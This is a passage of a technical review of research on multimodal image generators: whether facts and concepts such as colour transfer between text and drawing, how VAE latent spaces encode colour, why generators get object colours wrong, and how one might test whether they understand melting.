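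### What text adds to a model that also draws

Meta's August 2026 study of unified multimodal models, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, provides the best large-scale support for the view. The researchers trained models from scratch on 50 billion tokens of picture data and added between zero and 200 billion tokens of text. With more text, the models got better at every type of question about pictures tested, and they generated pictures that matched the prompts better.

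Better reading of prompts could explain that last improvement, but not why the drawing loss also fell when the models drew without any prompt. The Meta researchers consider this second result consistent with the Platonic hypothesis, since learning from text may give a network a structure that also fits pictures.

Adding examples of interpreting pictures to a fixed amount of drawing data greatly improved drawing, but adding them to a fixed amount of text slightly harmed language ability. Adding drawing data helped neither language nor interpretation. If all three tasks simply relied on one shared model of the world, one would expect drawing data to help the other two at least a little.

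Another experiment in the study further weakens the Platonic interpretation. The researchers kept the drawing data the same and varied the text, using either ordinary web text or "words" that were each a single letter repeated several times, which contain no information about clocks, candles or anything else. Both lowered the drawing loss, but the repeated letters lowered it more, by 0.0153 for pictures with captions and 0.0168 for pictures without.

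The same pattern held from pictures to text. Training on pictures of a single solid colour improved the models' predictions of ordinary text, while training on real photographs made them slightly worse. The researchers think an easy second task helps the network while using little of its capacity, whereas a difficult one competes with the first task for that capacity. Extra training steps are unlikely to be the cause, because a model that processed both kinds of data but learned from only one performed about the same as one that received only that kind.

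Ordinary text improved drawing compared with no text, so it may well contribute knowledge about the world too. But some of the improvement evidently comes from something more general than knowledge, and the overall scores do not separate the two effects.

The finding that learning to draw doesn't help a model interpret pictures may depend on what the model has to predict when it learns to draw. In *UMM-JEPA*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the features that its own vision encoder would extract from a picture, starting with a coarse version and adding detail. After this training, they attached a separate network to produce the pixels. The model averaged 51.71 on 16 tests of visual ability, compared with 46.36 for a model trained only to interpret pictures. Giving the interpretation-only model the same additional data made almost no difference to its score.

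Zhou and colleagues think drawing usually fails to help because it trains the model on numbers that interpretation never uses. That can't be the whole explanation, since Meta's default design also drew in the feature space of a vision encoder from the same family as theirs. Among other differences, Zhou and colleagues' model makes its predictions from coarse to fine and starts from an existing language model.

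### Withholding a concept from one task

The Meta researchers used CLEVR scenes to test whether a particular concept passes from one task to another, which average scores can't show. For each scene, they produced training data consisting of a drawing example, a caption to write and some questions to answer. They then removed every mention of one concept, such as "yellow", from the drawing examples but kept it in the captions and questions, or did the reverse. For comparison, they trained one model with the concept in every task and another with the concept in none.

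As mentioned earlier, colour did not transfer from understanding to drawing. Neither did shape, and neither concept transferred from drawing to understanding. A model that had drawn yellow objects was no better at answering questions about them than one that had never encountered yellow.

Concepts of relation, size and count transferred from understanding to drawing. Models that had learned "behind" or "large" only from captions and questions drew them better than models that had never encountered them. Learning to draw a concept generally did not improve understanding of it, except for count, where there was a small benefit.

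The difference may arise because relations, sizes and counts mostly rearrange things the model can already draw. If it can draw a cube and a sphere, it only needs to learn from the questions where to put them. To draw yellow, it has to produce values it has never produced. The Meta researchers suggest that drawing and interpretation need incompatible representations, with dense detail for drawing and sparse meaning for interpretation. This is hard to reconcile with their default design, which uses the same encoder's features for both tasks. If the CLEVR models used this design, they had received yellow objects as input in the same format in which they failed to draw them.

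After these failures, the researchers trained the models for another 2,000 steps on data that included the missing concept in both tasks, and tested them every 200 steps. Models that had previously drawn a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it faster than models that had never encountered it, and their accuracy, averaged over this period, was higher by 0.133 to 0.273. The models had therefore learned something useful from drawing, even though they could not use it to answer questions straight away. Park and colleagues had found a similar gap between a model having an ability and users being able to elicit it with a prompt.

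By contrast, learning to interpret images first gave the model practically no head start in learning to draw a colour, and only a small one for shapes. So the detailed knowledge needed for drawing seems to help with answering questions more than the reverse, at least for these simple properties and once the model has some examples that connect the two tasks.

### Facts taught only through pictures

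Removing "yellow" from a model's data works only if the researchers control all of its training, which limits the test to small models. With larger models, they can teach facts that nobody has ever written down. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026), Li, Hong and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI invented 350 facts about a place called MagicWorld. One was that a player called Arvenbrock wears the number 10. They trained three existing models to draw these things, using about 25 pictures for each fact. The captions mentioned Arvenbrock's jersey but never the number.

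They then had the models draw each thing again, and separately asked about it in text. These are the results for SenseNova-U1, the best of the three, in per cent:

| Fact | Drawn correctly | Stated correctly | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on a jersey | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| Title of a book | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape of a badge | 98 | 20 | 20 |
| Larger of two countries on a map | 98 | 68 | 50 |
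| Number of objects in a collection | 34 | 32 | 25 |
| Colour of a font | 32 | 20 | 16.7 |
| Arrangement of stripes on a flag | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model drew the right shape for 49 of 50 badges, but its text answers about their shapes were no better than guesses. Its best result in text was in identifying the larger country, with 34 correct answers out of 50, where guessing would give about 25. The other two models, BAGEL and GLM-Omni, drew 31% and 54% of the facts correctly but scored below chance in text. The models had practised answering unrelated questions in the same format, so unfamiliarity with the format is unlikely to explain the failures.

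The models could use some of the knowledge once the researchers taught them to connect the two tasks. The researchers added written questions and answers about half of the things in each category and tested the models on the other half. In the test half, SenseNova-U1 now gave the correct shape for 68% of the badges and the correct answer for every map, even though it had learned these facts only from pictures. For jersey numbers and book titles, the models could usually answer the questions they had practised but still got every question in the test half wrong.

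Li and colleagues also tried training examples in which the model draws a picture, inspects it and then answers. On average, this worked better than written questions alone, and it raised GLM-Omni's accuracy on shapes from 12% to 64%. When they removed the pictures in these examples from the loss, average accuracy fell by half, so the drawing itself contributed.

After this training, they let the models draw before answering a test question. GLM-Omni's accuracy on jersey numbers rose from zero to 36%, and SenseNova-U1's from zero to 20%. The test had 25 jerseys, so these are nine and five correct answers. The models had stored the numbers in a form they could retrieve by drawing a jersey and reading it, but not by answering directly.

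### Drawing a film poster and describing it

A similar gap exists in commercial systems. In *Modal Aphasia*, whose title refers to the loss of language ability in people, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The poster for the second Harry Potter film shows Harry with a sword, but ChatGPT-5 described him with a wand.

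The researchers used another AI model to write a list of requirements for each poster and to grade the results, which they checked by hand. The descriptions failed 45% of the requirements and the drawings about 6%. Around three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were false statements, and the rest were omissions. The exact figures depend on how the researchers made the lists. To catch invented characters and objects, they collected those that appeared in the model's drawings and descriptions, then added a requirement that each be absent. Descriptions with many inventions therefore added requirements that they were likely to fail.

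The internet may also contain many more copies of these posters than detailed descriptions of them. Aerni and colleagues therefore ran controlled experiments on two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They created 600 portraits of fictional people, one for each combination of eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessory, and trained the models to draw each person from their name. The models learned to draw these features fairly accurately, but when asked multiple-choice questions about them, they did about a third as well, barely better than guessing.

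During this training, the researchers changed only the language model at the core of each system, not the parts that encode and decode pictures. What the models learned about the faces must therefore be in the same network that answers the questions, but sharing weights was not enough to make that knowledge available in words.

In another experiment, they invented words for shapes, positions, colours and background patterns. A triangle, for instance, was a "leamasifer". After training on 80% of the possible combinations, the models could draw most of the others accurately, which means they had learned what the separate words stood for. But the models could rarely translate the words into English. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right position in about 97% of its pictures, yet its answers about what the position words meant were less accurate than guesses.

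A generator can therefore recombine a concept correctly in pictures without being able to explain it, so a model's own account is poor evidence of what it has learned. For the same reason, safeguards applied only to text may leave the same concepts accessible in pictures.

### Facts taught in text and then drawn

Most image generators depend on the opposite direction, from text to pictures. Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this direction in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, using a set of experiments called UniSandbox. They trained the language part of several models on written profiles of fictional people. One profile describes Kaelorix as a blond boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. After checking in text that the models had learned the profiles, the researchers prompted the models to draw, for example, Kaelorix's favourite fruit.

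The models rarely succeeded, with overall success rates of 4% for Janus-Pro, 6% for BAGEL, 8% for Qwen-Image and 16% for Blip3o. The Qwen-Image result is particularly relevant because that model has the usual design, in which a generator receives vectors from a language model. Even when the language model knows a new fact, the vectors may not convey it in a form that the generator can use.

When BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before drawing, its overall success rose from 6% to 44%. Once the model has written "strawberries", it only has to follow an ordinary prompt. Success rose only from zero to 15% on prompts that gave a person's preferences and asked for a portrait of that person. Language models have the same difficulty in text, where they often can't answer that B is A after learning that A is B.

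The pattern was the same for simple arithmetic. When asked to draw 3 − 2 erasers, or to solve similar one-step problems, BAGEL drew the right number 7% of the time without written reasoning and 60% of the time with it. Niu and colleagues then trained it on correct pictures that it had made with written reasoning, but left the reasoning out of the training examples. Its success rate without written reasoning rose to 29%, so training can teach a model to make part of the connection internally.

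When a system uses a language model to rewrite prompts, its pictures may reflect facts that the image generator could not have retrieved on its own.

### How text can help in general when single facts fail to transfer

The general benefit Meta found is an average over a vast number of predictions, so it is compatible with the failures to transfer single facts. Text can improve that average by helping the network learn broadly useful operations, such as linking parts of the input that belong together, without transferring any particular fact. In the extreme case, the text made of repeated letters improved drawing even though it contained no facts to transfer.

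Training also gives a model little reason to make a fact available in a task where it never comes up. To reduce the loss on pictures of Arvenbrock's jersey, the network has to connect the name to an image of the number 10. The loss would not fall further if the name also led to "10" in a written answer. The two outputs can therefore depend on separate connections, even in the same weights. This would explain why examples that link the tasks help, and why drawing first helps even more. It also fits the head start in the CLEVR experiment, since the model had already learned part of what it needed and lacked only the connection.

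Jersey numbers are a particularly hard test because they can't be inferred from anything else. The Platonic hypothesis is about patterns across many things, such as the way melting appears with wax, ice, puddles and drips in both texts and pictures. Even if a model learned nothing about the appearance of melting from one sentence, thousands of sentences could put the word close to others it can already depict. A player's number has no such connections, so the failures with invented facts don't rule out transfer for ordinary concepts.

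This argument doesn't explain the failure with colour in CLEVR. The models were trained on pictures of yellow objects paired with the word, so they had all the information they needed and still could not use it to draw. But those pictures showed only a few colours on simple shapes. In ordinary text, "yellow" appears with bananas, lemons and school buses, and Huh and colleagues report that language models arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours.

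A standard text-to-image generator also needs less transfer than these tests required. Its training pictures come with captions, so it learns directly how to turn text vectors into pictures. Only the similarities between words have to carry over from the encoder's earlier training. A closer test would remove every caption and picture of melting from the generator's training data, keep the word in the encoder's training text, and then ask for a melting clock. None of these experiments did that with an ordinary word.

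## Colour: whether the generator holds an identifiable internal map

The transfer experiments evaluated models mainly by the images and text they produced. Researchers can also study how a generator represents colour internally, because they can measure the colour of any part of a picture and compare it with the network's internal values. If generators learn any concept without explicit instruction, colour should be one of the easiest to locate.

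### A colour wheel in the latent space

Pach and colleagues searched the latent space of FLUX-dev. They made 400 pictures, each a single solid colour, sampling hue, saturation and brightness evenly. They used the VAE's encoder to turn each picture into a latent grid, then averaged its patches to get one vector per colour.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Three directions accounted for 100% of the variation among the 400 vectors, so all the colours lie in a flat, three-dimensional slice of a much larger space.

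The first direction in this slice runs from light to dark. In the plane of the other two, the hues form a circle, with greys at the centre and the most saturated colours at the edge. The shape resembles two cones joined at their bases, with white at one tip and black at the other. Design software uses the same arrangement, called HSL (hue, saturation and lightness). The VAE learned it without colour words, since its objective involves only pictures. The VAEs of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image gave similar results.

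### Finding the colour of one point

Pach and colleagues worked out formulas that convert a point in the slice to an ordinary colour. They need only eight reference points, which come from encoding plain black, white, red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta pictures. Let $c$ be the point, $b$ and $w$ the reference points for black and white, and $a=w-b$ the line between them. Lightness is how far up that line the point lies:

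$$l=\frac{\lVert \mathrm{proj}_a(c-b)\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_a$ is the part of a vector that runs along $a$. Hue is an angle around the line. If the point's direction falls between two neighbouring reference hues $\theta_k$ and $\theta_{k+1}$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the angle between them that it has covered, then

$$h=\theta_k+\alpha\,(\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k)$$

Saturation is the distance from the black–white line, divided by the greatest distance possible at that lightness:

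$$s=\frac{\lVert c-c_L\rVert}{R\,(1-|2l-1|)}$$

where $c_L$ is the nearest point on the line and $R$ is the radius of the hue circle in that direction.

A point halfway up the line, in a direction halfway between red (0°) and yellow (60°), has an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and a hue of 30°, which is orange. At the full distance $R$ from the line, its saturation is 1 and the colour is pure orange (#FF7F00). At half that distance, the saturation is 0.5 and the orange is muted. If the point then moves down to a lightness of 0.25 but stays the same distance from the line, the greatest possible distance also halves, so the saturation is 1 again and the colour is a dark orange that most people would call brown.

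### Predicting and changing colours during generation

FLUX-dev built each picture in 50 steps, and Pach and colleagues wanted to identify its colours before the final step. Every patch starts as noise near the centre of the map and moves outwards as the picture forms. In pictures of plain walls in 26 colours, the average distance from the centre along the light–dark direction grew from 0.02 at the start to 0.58 at step 10 and 4.94 at step 50. To read a patch's position along that direction at step 10, the researchers therefore multiplied its distance from the centre by about 8.5 before applying the formulas.

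The researchers measured errors with CIEDE2000, a measure of how different two colours look, in which black and white are 100 units apart. For pictures of everyday objects, the average colour the formulas predicted at step 10 was 13 units from the final one. Running the full VAE decoder on the unfinished picture gave the same error. For the walls, the formulas were off by 9 units at that step and the decoder by 23, but the researchers had calculated the stretching factors from those same walls. Even at step 50, the formulas were off by 10 units for the average colour of the objects, so they are only approximate.

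Pach and colleagues tested whether the generator network responds to these coordinates, which a successful prediction doesn't show. They moved the coordinates towards a target colour at step 9, then let the network finish the picture from a prompt that did not mention the colour. In the table, accuracy comes from GenEval, which checks for basic colours, and the other columns come from a stricter test with 51 exact colours.

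| How the colour was specified | Accuracy | Hue error | Colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 9% | 86° | 42 |
| In the prompt | 79% | 30° | 23 |
| By moving the whole picture's coordinates | 72% | 18° | 16 |
| By moving only the object's coordinates | 68% | 14° | 14 |

The intervention was nearly as good as a prompt at producing basic colours, and better at producing exact ones. The test of exact colours somewhat favoured the intervention, though, because it used the exact colour value, while the prompts contained only names such as "spring green".

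The network also adapted the rest of the picture to the new colour. When Pach and colleagues changed the colour of a crystal ball, its reflection on the table and the smoke around it changed too. A steak they made red looked raw, and a tree stump they made green looked mossy. These side effects are good evidence that the generator network uses the colour coordinates. But the coordinates don't indicate which object a patch belongs to, so the researchers had to find an object's patches from the network's attention before they could recolour it alone.

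### Older encoders and real photographs

Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025), in *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, found a less tidy version of this map in Stable Diffusion, whose latent grid has four numbers, or channels, at each position. They encoded 300 solid colours and found that the first three directions accounted for 54.6%, 31.7% and 13.5% of the variation. The first roughly followed brightness, with a correlation of 0.72. The other two formed a hue circle, with green opposite magenta on one axis and blue opposite orange on the other.

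They also encoded grey patterns and decoded them from one channel at a time to find out which channels carry shape. The main blue–orange channel recovered 56% of the structure that all four channels recovered together, while the main green–magenta channel recovered only 4%. Some of the numbers that represent colour therefore also represent shape, which solid-colour pictures could not have revealed.

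*On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang et al., 2026) tested five VAEs, with between 4 and 32 channels, on photographs. Adding a small constant to one channel at every position changed the decoded photo's colour but not its content. Larger constants also changed its edges and textures. A single channel usually shifted the colour in a mixed direction, but combinations of channels gave one brightness axis and two axes of opposing colours.

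The researchers found the same axes by approximating each encoder with a linear formula and calculating which patterns affected it most. This evidence is weaker because the formula explained about 65% of the VAEs' behaviour on average, and none of it in one test of Stable Diffusion 3.

### Why one brightness axis and two colour axes

Santamaria and colleagues attribute these axes to the statistics of natural pictures. A picture file stores red, green and blue values for each pixel, and in most scenes the three rise and fall together, because a surface in sunlight reflects more of every colour than the same surface in shade. Suppose, for illustration, that each value has a variance of 1 and that every pair has a correlation of 0.9:

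$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.9\\0.9&1&0.9\\0.9&0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $C$ by $(1,1,1)$ gives 2.8 times the same vector, so 2.8 of the total variance of 3, or 93%, lies in the direction that raises red, green and blue together, which is brightness. Multiplying $C$ by $(1,0,-1)$ or $(1,-2,1)$ gives 0.1 times the same vector, so the remaining 7% is split equally between red versus blue and magenta versus green.

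In this example the two colour axes have equal variance, so any other pair at right angles in the same plane would fit equally well. The correlation between red and blue could plausibly be lower, at 0.8, because their wavelengths are farthest apart. The variances would then differ, with 0.2 for the red–blue axis and about 0.07 for the magenta–green axis. These two axes are close to the colour axes in Stable Diffusion.

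Representing colour as brightness and two colour differences would help an encoder with limited space, because these three values are uncorrelated, while separate red, green and blue values would mostly repeat one another. Santamaria and colleagues point out that researchers have used the same argument since the 1980s to explain why human vision has a brightness signal and two opponent-colour signals.

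The best evidence for this explanation comes from small autoencoders that Santamaria and colleagues trained from scratch on natural pictures. In networks with only three latent channels, one channel came to control brightness and the other two controlled opposing colours. This happened even in plain autoencoders, whose objective doesn't favour any particular set of axes, so they could equally well have kept red, green and blue. A better test would be to train the same networks on pictures with uncorrelated colour values. If the explanation is right, the brightness and opposing-colour axes should disappear.

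### How much the RGB values already contain

The hue circle needs much less explanation, because the pixel values contain one before any training. All possible colours form a cube whose three dimensions are the amounts of red, green and blue. Black and white are at opposite corners, and the greys lie on the diagonal between them. The other six corners form a regular hexagon when viewed along that diagonal, in the order red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. The midpoint of the edge between red and yellow is the same pure orange as before, at exactly 30°. An encoder that only stretched and rotated the cube would also have a hue circle.

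The 100% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because a solid colour consists of only three numbers. Principal component analysis of the raw pixel values would also find three directions that account for all the variance, with brightness first. If colours are sampled evenly by hue, saturation and brightness, as in Pach and colleagues' experiment, a short calculation shows that 73% of the variance in the raw values lies along the grey diagonal and 13.6% along each of two colour axes.

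This deflationary reading explains the circle, but not all of the findings. An encoder is a non-linear network and could have bent the cube into a curved shape, yet the colours stayed in a flat slice. With evenly spaced hues, raw pixel values would give both colour axes the same share, but Stable Diffusion's encoder gave green–magenta more than twice as much as blue–orange. Perhaps it stretches green–magenta because natural pictures vary little in that direction and would otherwise use only a small part of the available range. Neither study tested this.

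Colour is also an unusually favourable case because the VAE takes colour values as input. A picture file has no comparable numbers for melting.

### From colour words to the map

The VAE never receives the prompt, so the text encoder and the generator network must link the word "yellow" to a region of the map. In the CLEVR experiments, models could not learn to draw a colour from captioning and question-answering alone. But text could help by placing the words for similar colours close together.

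Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for such an arrangement in language models trained only on text. They compared the similarities between the models' vectors for 18 common colour words with distances in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match how different two colours look to people. The agreement was statistically significant but modest. The highest rank correlation was 0.33, which means that for two pairs of colours picked at random, the model's vectors and CIELAB give the same answer about which pair is more alike about two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance.

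The study's other result looks much stronger. A linear formula predicted the CIELAB position of colour samples from word vectors, and it explained about 75 percentage points more of the variance than when the colours were shuffled. However, simple counts of which words occur together did nearly as well, with 70 to 72 points. The inputs also contained information from people who could see the samples, because each input was the average of the vectors for the colour names that 51 people gave a sample. If 30 people call a sample blue and 21 call it green, its colour probably lies between the two, so even arbitrary vectors for the colour words might have given good predictions.

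*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) reports that later studies found similar structure in other language models. It also describes a comparison of sixteen networks with human judgments of colour similarity, in which CLIP came closest.

*Color Me Correctly* (Tsai, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher average correlation, 0.924, between CIELAB distances and distances between colour words in text embeddings. Tsai, Yeo and colleagues describe the correlation across all eleven basic colour words as weak. They then divided the words into warm, neutral and cool groups, calculated a correlation within each and averaged the three to get 0.924. The groups have only three or four words each, so the average covers 15 of the 55 distances and leaves out those between groups, such as red to blue. The cool group has just three distances, and random distances would be in the right order one time in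 six.

An intervention by Tsai and colleagues is more persuasive. They blended the vectors for "orange" and "yellow" in different proportions and inserted each blend into a prompt for a car. As the proportion of "yellow" increased, the car shifted smoothly from orange to yellow. At least between these neighbouring colours, positions in the text space correspond to positions in the colour map.

The correspondence is less reliable for colours named after things. When Tsai and colleagues asked for "rose red", the generator drew roses. For "jungle green", it added a jungle to the background, and for "Duke blue", Duke University's colour, it put the word "DUKE" on a boy's shirt.

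Numerical colour codes are harder still. *NumColor* (2026) explains that the text encoder splits a code such as #7B3F00 into meaningless fragments, and that even a code kept whole would have no perceptual meaning in the encoder's space. *GenColorBench* (Butt, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested nine generators on more than 44,000 prompts about colour. FLUX produced the right colour for 34% of the colour names and 9% of the numerical codes.

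Santamaria and colleagues worked around the problem by replacing each code with the nearest colour name, so that "a car of color #7B3F00" became "a brown car". They then moved the car's latents towards the exact shade in the later steps of generation. On a set of standard web colours, this raised FLUX's accuracy from 6% to 81%. The latent space can clearly represent colours that the prompt alone fails to produce. The researchers conclude that generators "simply do not use" this colour structure. That seems too strong, because FLUX-dev adapted reflections and smoke to a new colour. The generators seem instead to have trouble linking the code to the internal map. Newer ones may already do this better, since FLUX.2 scored 43% on a smaller version of the same test without the intervention.

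### Which object has which colour

A map of colours doesn't specify what colour a lemon usually is, or which of two objects in a scene is yellow. A network can encode the usual colour of lemons and still make the wrong object yellow.

An early example comes from *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022), in which Yamada, Tang and colleagues showed CLIP pictures of fruit and vegetables and tested which of five colour words it matched to a named object. CLIP was almost always right when the picture contained one object. With two, it did worse than guessing and chose the other object's colour about 80% of the time, for example matching "purple" to a lemon beside an aubergine.

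Yamada and colleagues suggest that CLIP treats a picture as a bag of concepts. In a picture of a lemon and an aubergine, the word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its yellow, so CLIP calls the lemon "purple" because that colour word best accounts for the aubergine. If so, the error depends on CLIP having learned that aubergines are purple. When the researchers tested this with pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, CLIP chose almost randomly between the two colours in the picture. The bias was also weaker in models trained to write captions, and nearly absent in one trained only to predict the next token.

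CLIP doesn't generate images, so this experiment doesn't show how a generator assigns colours. Butt and colleagues tested nine generators directly, and the best produced the right colour for 50% of colour names. The best score fell to 24% when the prompt placed the object in a scene and the colour had to appear on the right object, and to 11% when the prompt included several objects in different colours.

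A generator could get these scores without usually drawing a blue car when the prompt asks for a red one, because many of the prompts used subtle shades and the object's main colour had to pass three separate tests of closeness to the requested one. Accuracy was 8 to 20 points higher for basic colours than for intermediate ones. The generators were also better at colouring clothes, furniture and vehicles than animals, fruit and vegetables. Butt and colleagues put this down to associations the generators memorised from their training data, such as yellow with bananas.

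*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces such an association inside the generator network of FLUX-schnell. The researchers replaced some of the network's layers with close approximations made of many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time, to calculate how strongly each feature drives later ones. One feature in the part of the network that processes the picture responds to red regions of any object. It receives signals from colour words and from the names of things that are usually red.

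With the prompt "a white stop sign", features for "stop sign" activate the red feature while features for "white" suppress it, and the sign often comes out red. Across eight prompts that requested unusual colours for typically red things, FLUX-schnell used the requested colour in 36% of pictures. Suppressing the red feature raised this to 56%, and also suppressing three features that link object names to red raised it to 82%. The same approach worked in FLUX-dev and, less well, in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

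This is direct evidence that an object's usual colour reaches the picture through the features for its name. However, the researchers reversed each feature's effect and made it 80 times as strong, far beyond anything that happens in ordinary generation. They also tried a simpler method of choosing the three additional features, based on which ones tend to be active together with the red feature. This gave the requested colour in 77% of pictures, which is not significantly different from 82%, but it destroyed the object in 22% of pictures instead of 14%.

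Most of the damage from intervening on the traced features came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry on a white plate. The intervention destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures. Mazur and colleagues think red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so suppressing the link between the two removes the fruit as well. A stop sign is also recognisable by its shape and lettering, which may be why it is easier to turn white.

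## Melting: whether the generator learns a process or a look

Image files store values for colour but not for melting, so an image generator has to infer melting from outlines, shine and surroundings. When it draws a melted candle correctly, it may have learned how melting works or only what melted things look like.

### The look and the process

The generator may have learned only what melted things look like. They tend to have drips, sagging edges, a glossy surface and a puddle underneath. A network could learn these features from pictures of candles, chocolate and cheese, then add them to whatever object the prompt names, without representing anything about why objects melt.

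Or it may have learned a process. Heat turns a solid into a liquid, usually starting where the object is hottest or thinnest. The object loses its shape, the solid part shrinks as the liquid spreads, and the liquid keeps the material and roughly the colour of the original. If nothing evaporates or runs out of view, the total mass stays the same:

$$\rho_s V_s(t)+\rho_l V_l(t)=\text{constant}$$

Here $V_s$ and $V_l$ are the volumes of solid and liquid at time $t$, and $\rho_s$ and $\rho_l$ are their densities. A 2 cm ice cube has a volume of 8 cm³ and melts into about 7.3 cm³ of water. In a puddle 2 mm deep, this water covers a circle nearly 7 cm across. A picture of a sliver of ice in a puddle no wider than the original cube looks like melting, but most of the water is missing.

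Learning the process of melting and learning its look are harder to tell apart in video. A model could learn the sequence of appearances from time-lapse footage (an ice cube, then a smaller cube in a puddle, then only a puddle) without learning the process behind it. Getting the order right is therefore weaker evidence that the model has learned the process than responding correctly when the heat or the material changes.

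A third possibility is that the generator has copied a particular picture. If it can show an object melting when its training data had no pictures of that object melting, it isn't simply copying. But it could do this by applying a learned look to any object, so the result doesn't show that it has learned the process.

### Why a melting clock is a poor test

The melting clock fails as a test partly because a generator could reproduce Dalí's painting from its training data. Dalí's watches also droop over a branch and a ledge with no heat source and no puddle, so they aren't melting in the physical sense. A real brass clock would need to reach about 900 °C, and its parts would fail one at a time. Most users would reject a physically accurate picture of this but be satisfied with one from a generator that had learned only the look of melting.

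A blue plastic comb on a hot stove would be a better test. People rarely photograph melting combs, though researchers would have to check this in the training data. A comb is made of one material, which softens at temperatures a stove easily reaches, and its thin teeth should go before its spine. The researchers could give a video model a photo of the comb as its first frame, with a prompt that mentions the stove but not melting, then change one thing at a time:

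| Test | If the model learned a look | If it learned a process |
|---|---|---|
| Leave "melting" out of the prompt | The comb stays solid | The comb melts anyway |
| Heat only one end | Drips appear in the usual places | The heated end softens first |
| Compare the comb with the puddle | Drips appear but the comb keeps its size | The comb shrinks as the puddle grows |
| Examine the liquid | It may look like wax, chocolate or water | It is blue plastic |
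| Turn the stove off halfway | The melting continues | The comb sets in its new shape |
| Use a wooden comb | It drips if the prompt says "melting" | It chars |

The last two rows are the most informative because ordinary footage of melting rarely shows either case. Researchers would want dozens of objects, with several videos of each, because a model could succeed or fail on a comb for reasons specific to combs.

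A still-image generator can't show the order of events, but researchers could give it the same prompts and check the colour of the liquid, the heated end and the amount of missing solid. Pixel art would make the last check almost exact. In *PixelBench*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) had language models draw pixel art by writing code, and one editing task was to melt an ice cream. Researchers could count the coloured cells lost from the scoop and those added to the puddle. Hong and colleagues instead asked artists and an AI judge to assess each picture's overall quality and how well it followed the instruction.

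### Learning "melted" from photographs

Researchers taught computers to recognise the look of melting well before current image generators existed. In *Discovering States and Transformations in Image Collections*, Isola, Lim and Adelson (2015) treated "melted" as a smooth, goopy visual style with drips. They expected it to look much the same in chocolate, sugar and butter, so that a system could learn it from two of these and recognise it in the third.

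They started with 249 nouns and 115 adjectives and downloaded up to 50 pictures for each suitable pair, such as "cooked fish". To find suitable pairs, they measured how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, the same quantity as in Huh and colleagues' theorem. This method favours combinations that people often write about, so it would be unlikely to select "melted clock".

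The system used a simple classifier for each adjective, trained on features from an existing image-recognition network. Training always excluded the test noun, so a system tested on butter had no pictures of butter in any state in its training set. It was much better than chance at listing the transformations in a collection of pictures, with an average precision of 0.39 against 0.11 for a random order. But it chose the right state for individual pictures only about 12% of the time. It tended to do better on nouns with close synonyms in the training set, though the correlation was weak (0.28).

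When the system processed a collection of tomato pictures, it identified "melted" as one of their states. A cooked tomato can be soft, shiny and runny, but it hasn't melted. This is the kind of mistake one would expect from a system that has learned only what melted things look like.

Isola and colleagues point out that a single still picture doesn't show a transformation. They reconstructed transformations by sorting separate photos by how much more strongly each matched an adjective than its opposite, so a pair of words such as "raw" and "cooked" set the direction. An image generator trained on captioned stills has the same problem, because its training data may include whole candles and melted candles without showing one turn into the other. It can learn the order only from captions, half-melted examples or the text encoder.

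Later work used video. *Learning Object State Changes in Videos* (2023) divides each change into an initial, a transitional and an end state. It gives melting butter and melting marshmallow the same label so that a recogniser can apply what it learns about one to the other. *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (2025) lists several more datasets, including M³-VOS, which covers objects changing between solid, liquid and gas. These projects explicitly teach systems about physical states, but the systems recognise or track objects rather than generate images of them.

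### Empty shelves and full ones

Image generators have trouble even with states that involve no physics. In *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems*, Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram (2025) give the example of a prompt for a kitchen counter without food, which produces a counter covered in food. They suspect that shelves and counters in training pictures usually have things on them, and that captions rarely mention what is absent.

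The researchers tried to fix this with synthetic pictures. A language model listed about 3,000 common objects and wrote prompts for them in empty or absent states. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open generator, drew the pictures. GPT-4o-mini discarded those that showed the wrong state and reworded the captions, so that "an empty table" might become "a table without any bottle or book". The researchers then fine-tuned five generators on the remaining 7,600 captioned pictures.

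Before fine-tuning, the five models were right on 19% to 38% of 200 test prompts about empty or absent things. Afterwards they were right on 44% to 56%, an average gain of 24.6 percentage points. FLUX-dev improved the most, from 19% to 56%. On a harder set of 214 prompts from an existing benchmark, scores rose from 11–16% to 21–23%.

GPT-4o-mini both selected the training pictures and judged the results, so the models may have learned to satisfy that judge. But a separate automatic measure also rose by 17.2 points on the 200 prompts, so the gains are probably not just an artefact of the judge. The models occasionally made pictures worse by overdoing the emptiness and drawing the object itself badly.

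Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved from 38% to 54% after training on its own pictures. The only new information came from GPT-4o-mini, which accepted some of the pictures and reworded the captions. The model must already have been able to draw many empty objects, and the training made it do so more reliably. As in Park and colleagues' experiments, a generator's failure on ordinary prompts doesn't prove that it lacks the concept.

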